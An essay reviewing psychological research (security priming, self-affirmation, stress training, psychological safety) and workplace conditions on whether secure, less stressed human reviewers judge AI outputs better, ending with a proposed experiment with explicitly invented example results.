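Mikulincer and Arad tested whether security makes people more open to new information in *Attachment working models and cognitive openness in close relationships* (1999). In three studies, people described a romantic partner, received information that contradicted their expectations, and described the partner again. In the third study, half of them were first primed to feel secure. Secure people revised their descriptions more and remembered more of the surprising information, but mainly when the surprise was pleasant. A committee deciding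 whether to release an AI model needs to be open to unpleasant surprises, such as learning that the model is more dangerous than it thought.

A later meta-analysis of 120 studies with 18,949 people found that security priming had an average effect size of 0.51. The effect was largest for feelings (0.62) and smaller for thinking (0.45) and behaviour (0.44). Evidence of publication bias was mixed. Even the effect on thinking is more than twice as large as the harm acute stress does to working memory, which is surprising because priming can be as slight as looking at a picture.

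"Thinking" also covers much more than good judgment. *Attachment anxiety benefits from security priming*, a 2018 study, reports better working memory in anxiously attached people after priming, which could help a reviewer. But in *The cognitive compass of attachment*, Kamza (2026) measured how quickly 70 people recognised words after imagining a secure, insecure or neutral scene. The groups differed on words about closeness and distance, but not on other positive, negative or neutral words. Priming may therefore bring relationships to mind without changing thought more widely, though a study with groups this small could easily miss an effect.

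Priming in general has had a bad reputation since 2012, when Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce a famous experiment in which words about old age made students walk more slowly. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, pooled 351 studies and found an average effect on behaviour of 0.37, which changed little when they adjusted for publication bias. So priming may well affect behaviour, but we can't tell from the average which experiments to trust. Mikulincer also supports his theory with the finding that secure people react less defensively to reminders of death. Large replications have since failed to find that such reminders make people defensive, so there may have been no defensiveness for security to reduce.

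*Can a One-Time Subtle Attachment Security Priming Impact Outcomes* (2025) tested the method outside the laboratory, using posters in two studies and a self-help guide in a third. The results broadly matched laboratory findings, and the researchers hope that pictures in hospitals and student housing could make people less defensive. The studies didn't test whether a poster would help anyone find a mistake in a safety report.

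### Writing about one's values

Self-affirmation more directly addresses how people respond to unwelcome evidence. According to a theory that Claude Steele proposed in 1988 and David Sherman and Geoffrey Cohen later developed, people want to think of themselves as good and competent, and resist evidence that suggests otherwise. Writing for a few minutes about something they value, such as their family, reminds them that their worth doesn't depend on the issue they are judging. An engineer who has spent two years on a model might then find it easier to accept that it is unsafe.

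In 2000, Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Steele asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to read evidence against their own view. Those who had first written about a personal value were more persuaded. Being more open to persuasion isn't necessarily better judgment, since bad evidence can persuade people too. Their third experiment, about abortion, is more reassuring because people who had affirmed their values became more critical of an advocate on their own side.

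Later results have been weaker. In 2015, Tracy Epton and colleagues pooled 144 tests of self-affirmation and health. Self-affirmation made people slightly more accepting of messages about health risks (effect size 0.17) and slightly more inclined to change their habits (0.14). It had a somewhat larger effect on their actual behavior (0.32).

In politics, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues (2022) brought together studies by several teams that had tested how different self-affirmation writing exercises affect policy attitudes, factual beliefs and belief in conspiracies. The exercises had little effect on any of them. These results suggest that self-affirmation wouldn't help a legislator accept an inconvenient fact about AI, and they are the best evidence on that question.

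An early large trial found that self-affirmation exercises raised the grades of some American pupils. Paul Hanselman and colleagues repeated the trial in the same school district with the same procedures. They found no benefit and could rule out an effect size larger than 0.10. Grades don't measure open-mindedness, but a company that got good results from such an exercise once could not count on getting them again.

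### Thinking differently about stress

Reappraisal means reinterpreting a stressful event, such as by treating a racing heart as a sign that the body is getting ready to perform. *The effects of rumination and reappraisal on repeated exposure to stress* (Langer, Wolf and Jentsch, 2026) put 91 people through a short version of the Trier test on two consecutive days. After the first test and again before the second, everyone answered written questions for 15 minutes. One group looked for positive interpretations of the test, another dwelt on what had gone wrong, and a control group wrote about jobs in general.

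Reappraisal didn't make cortisol return to normal faster or help people get used to the test by the second day. Those who tried it felt somewhat worse than the control group after writing. Men who tried it rated the test as less stressful but also felt less in control of it.

The most likely explanation is that people did the reappraisal badly. Two raters who didn't know the hypotheses judged that the reappraisal group's answers fitted the questions much less well than the other groups' answers did. Langer and colleagues suspect that reappraisal needs the same mental control that stress weakens, and suggest waiting at least half an hour after the stress begins before trying it. If they are right, a manager who tells a reviewer to look on the bright side just after an alarming output is doing so too soon.

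People who dwelt on what had gone wrong did not get used to the test. Their heart rates rose as much on the second day as on the first, while the control group's rose less. The cortisol results were similar but less certain. If a reviewer misses an error and the meeting afterward covers only what she did wrong, it might have a similar effect.

The experiment measured feelings and bodily responses, not judgment. Other experiments have tested whether reappraisal improves performance on tasks such as exams and speeches. A 2024 meta-analysis by Loïc Bosshard and Patrick Gomez found a small average benefit (0.23).

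### Practising under pressure

Stress-exposure training teaches people to perform well under stress rather than removing the stress. They learn how stress affects them, practise controlling it with techniques such as slow breathing, and then use those techniques in increasingly stressful exercises. In 1996, Teresa Saunders, James Driskell and colleagues pooled 37 studies of this method, with 1,837 participants in total. Their reported correlations are converted here to Cohen's d.

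| Benefit of training | Correlation | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Less anxiety about performing | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| Less state anxiety | 0.37 | 0.8 |
| Better performance under stress | 0.30 | 0.6 |

Training reduced anxiety about performing twice as much as it improved performance, so a company that evaluated a course only by asking staff how they felt would overestimate its value. Even so, the effect on performance, 0.6, is larger than most effects of stress on thinking. The true effect is probably smaller, because the analysis predates modern corrections for publication bias and most of the studies were small.

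Overseers would also need the skill to carry over to outputs they hadn't practised on. In a 2001 experiment, Driskell, Joan Johnston and Eduardo Salas trained people on one task with one source of stress, then changed the source of stress and the task. The benefits lasted through both changes. This is the best reason to try the method with AI reviewers, but it isn't evidence that *feeling* secure improves judgment, because trained people may perform better from practice and feel calmer because they know they can do the job.

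### What happens to people who speak up

Psychological safety, the shared belief that nobody will be punished for admitting an error, depends more on how a team behaves than on any one member's mood. When Amy Edmondson studied hospital units in the 1990s, she found, contrary to her expectation, that better-led units had more recorded medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to talk about them. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety asked for help and discussed mistakes more, and managers who received their work rated it more highly.

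A 2017 meta-analysis by M. Lance Frazier and colleagues, covering 136 samples and more than 22,000 people, found that teams with more psychological safety shared more information, learned more and performed better. But most of the underlying studies are surveys, and a team may feel safe because its work is going well. In 2023, Liat Eldor and colleagues reported that very high psychological safety was associated with worse performance on routine jobs. This is a reason for caution, because much of the work of reviewing AI output is routine.

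A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence that how people are treated affects their judgment. In 2015, Arieh Riskin and colleagues had 24 intensive-care teams treat a simulated premature baby whose condition suddenly worsened. A visiting "expert" made mildly rude remarks, unrelated to their work, to half the teams and neutral remarks to the rest. Judges who didn't know which teams had heard the rude remarks gave those teams' diagnoses an average score of 2.6, compared with 3.2 for the others. The teams treated rudely also shared less information and asked for less help, which seemed to explain part of the difference. This supports the claim that making people less secure worsens their judgment, but the experiment didn't test whether making them more secure improves it.

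Laws can also change what happens to people who speak up. In 2001, Denmark introduced confidential reporting for aviation, and air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes generally could not be punished for them. Reports to the country's air traffic control company rose from 15 in the previous year to 980 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection from punishment can't be credited with the whole increase, and more reports don't prove that flying became safer. But the increase was surely too large to be explained by controllers getting better at noticing mistakes, so they must already have been noticing many that they did not report.

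The same may be true of people who review AI outputs. Suppose a reviewer notices 14 of 20 harmful outputs but reports only half of those, so the company learns of seven. Training her to notice 16 would raise that to eight. Protection that led her to report 90% of what she notices would raise it to between 12 and 13, without improving her judgment. A company that doesn't know how much its reviewers leave unreported can't tell which problem to solve first.

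### Must people calm down before they can think about AI?

Some people in AI safety circles believe that people have to address their feelings before they can think clearly about AI. In the 2022 post *Here's the exit*, Valentine argued that many people who are terrified of AI keep thinking about it partly to avoid an inner pain that has little to do with AI. In his view, if someone's body is preparing for an emergency but nothing they do in the next few minutes will affect their survival, they are "not perceiving reality accurately".

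Valentine didn't deny that AI is dangerous. He claimed that frightened people can't help with the real problem until they become "sober", and that they make it worse if they try before then. His remedy was to pause whenever thoughts of AI doom arise, notice what the body is feeling, and carry on, repeating this over a long period.

Many readers recognised themselves in the post. One wrote that its advice would have made them happier and their work more useful. Others said they weren't frightened at all and still expected AI to wipe out humanity, so fear can't be the only reason people hold that belief. Another reader found the post distressing and stopped reading.

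The main objection was that the advice was all or nothing. One commenter argued that people have always done important work while gradually coming to terms with their fears. Another warned that working on one's emotions can become as endless a distraction as worrying about AI. The evidence supports them. Stress mostly has small effects on thinking, so calm may help people think well but isn't necessary.

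Another commenter imagined being locked in a room with no water and a five-digit lock on the door. Trying every code at one per second would take about 28 hours, so survival wouldn't depend on the next few minutes, but the prisoner would still have good reason to hurry. Someone replied that a pounding heart wouldn't help with the codes and that steady determination would work better. Both have a point, because a danger can be urgent even when panic doesn't help. The same is true of most decisions about AI.

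Valentine's theory is hard to test as he presented it, because he treated the wish to argue about it as a symptom of the addiction. But one reader suggested a fair test, in which one group works on a research problem in a state of doom and another in a state of calm, and their progress is compared.

### Changing the job instead

Companies can change working conditions, whatever workers feel, without waiting for the result of that test. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes several cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) where bad conditions made human checks nearly useless. In one, Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that got different amounts of help. Advisers could formally overrule it, but they had too much work and too little training,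 and some managers discouraged or banned overruling because they feared scrutiny from above.

The fear that played a part in this case was the managers', so making the advisers feel secure would not have lifted the ban. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, staff approved automated debt notices without proper checks because their targets rewarded volume, and those targets would have been the same however secure the staff felt.

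These cases show how oversight can fail, but not how much good conditions would improve it. Measuring that requires experiments on particular changes, and most of the good experiments come from outside AI.

**Time and order.** EDPS recommends matching the time for a review to the difficulty of the judgment. Deciding whether a driver in a photograph is breaking the law, for example, takes longer than checking that the photograph shows someone driving. Time limits lowered accuracy in the experiments described earlier, so more time is an obvious remedy, but reviewers also have to use it to think. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar methods, a delay and a button to request the AI's answer, with 199 people. Taken together,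 the three methods led to less overreliance than only explaining the AI's advice. People liked them less, however, so a company that judged its tools by user satisfaction would probably remove them.

Rest alone may not be enough if it comes with a heavier workload. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues (2020) compared two schedules for junior doctors in six children's intensive-care units, one with shifts of 24 hours or more and one with shifts of at most 16 hours. The doctors made serious errors more often on the shorter shifts (97 per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 79). They also had more patients each on that schedule, and the difference in errors disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this. Similarly, breaks may not help reviewers if their company still expects them to clear the same queue.

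*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes adjusting the workload automatically. Its example is a submarine technician who has to check security alerts while helping to operate the boat's combat system. Software would estimate how busy the technician is from data the boat already collects, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels. At busy times, the software would handle minor alerts itself and show the technician only the riskiest step in an AI's reasoning. When an outside connection made an attack more likely, it would show the technician more alerts.

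The proposal addresses a real problem. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and said that 83% were false alarms. A team that picked alerts at random would therefore miss about 510 of the roughly 760 real ones each day, however calm its members were. But nobody has tested the proposed system, and Conklin and colleagues call its central idea, that such data can predict when people will review badly, a hypothesis. They acknowledge that hiding alerts could make the technician complacent, so they would keep every hidden alert for later inspection and require people to review a sample.

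According to EDPS, reviewers can exercise real control only if they don't fear their employer's reaction when they overrule the system. It also warns against making them scapegoats. If someone misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage and why the procedures gave too little guidance, rather than why that person didn't stop the failure. Mitchell and colleagues would not put anyone who benefits from an approval in charge of giving it.

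Checking reviewers' work can itself make them feel threatened. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the AI's output and tracking whether reviewers approve it faster as the day goes on, but warn that employers could use these records to judge staff. A reviewer who expects to lose her job over a missed error has good reason to flag everything. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training.

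A company can decide in advance what it will do in a crisis, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait. Alexander Arriaga and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in surgery by putting 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest, with or without a checklist written beforehand. The teams missed 6% of the key steps when they had the checklist and 23% when they didn't. No exercise for changing feelings has shown nearly as large a benefit, though this result applies to emergencies that experts already understand. Nobody can write down the right response to an AI failure that nobody has imagined, but a company can decide in advance who may stop the system while people work out what to do.

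Mitchell and colleagues give another reason to prefer measures such as breaks, rotation, separate roles and planted errors. These don't rely on the reviewer's judgment in the moment, so they keep working when it gets worse, whereas a breathing exercise helps only if she notices that she needs it. But Mitchell and colleagues argue for these measures without testing them, and companies can use both kinds of measure. We don't yet know whether added security would improve judgment among people whose working conditions are already good.

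### An experiment that could settle it

To answer that question, researchers could recruit professional reviewers and have each of them check 120 AI outputs, 30 of which contain errors the researchers have planted. The reviewers would be randomly assigned to one of three groups:

- **Threat:** they will be paid €110, but one in four, chosen by lottery after the session, will lose €40.
- **Neutral:** they will be paid €100, and they spend five minutes writing about an ordinary day.
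- **Security:** they are told that their €100 is guaranteed whatever happens, and they spend five minutes writing about difficult problems they have coped with.

The threatened group would also write about an ordinary day. Average pay is the same in all three groups, and the lottery doesn't depend on how well people work, so everyone has the same financial reason to be accurate. The worry lasts for the whole session, unlike the stress of a speech that is already over.

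Half of each group would have 20 seconds to review each output, and the other half would have a minute. This would show whether security helps as much as extra time does, and whether it helps mainly when people are rushed. At several points, reviewers would report how afraid, angry and able to cope they felt. If the security group felt no more secure than the neutral group, the experiment would not have tested whether feeling more secure improves judgment.

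The researchers would calculate d′ and c for each reviewer. The results below are invented. Each cell gives the averages for the threat, neutral and security groups, in that order.

| d′ | c | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 0, 0, 0 | Threat harms judgment and added security improves it |
| 1.8, 2.0, 2.0 | 0, 0, 0 | Threat harms judgment, but adding security does nothing |
| 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | −0.3, 0, 0.3 | Feelings change how readily people raise alarms, not how well they judge |
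| 2.0, 2.0, 1.8 | 0, 0, 0.3 | Added security makes people careless |

In the third case, whether security helped or hurt would depend on how bad a missed error was compared with a false alarm.

Such an experiment would need many people. To have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* between two groups, each group needs about this many:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.2, about the size of stress's effect on working memory, would require 525 people per group, or 1,575 in all. With 30 planted errors, each reviewer's d′ would be uncertain by about 0.3, which is too imprecise to judge one person but precise enough to compare groups of this size. The researchers should preregister the smallest effect they would consider worth acting on, so that a null result could count as evidence against the claim.

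The threat of losing €40 is much milder than the threat of losing a job, and an error rate of one in four is far higher than most reviewers see. A company could deal with both problems by running a longer trial on its own staff. It would promise a random half of its review teams that nobody will be punished for an honest false alarm and that their contracts are safe for a year, and give the rest the same promises six months later. During those six months, it would plant occasional errors in the work that all the teams review.

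Reviewers in this trial could also mark any output they doubted in a record that only the researchers see. If the promises led reviewers to doubt more of the bad outputs and fewer of the good ones, security would have improved their judgment. If reviewers recorded the same doubts but raised the alarm about more of them, the promises would have made them more willing to voice doubts they already had.
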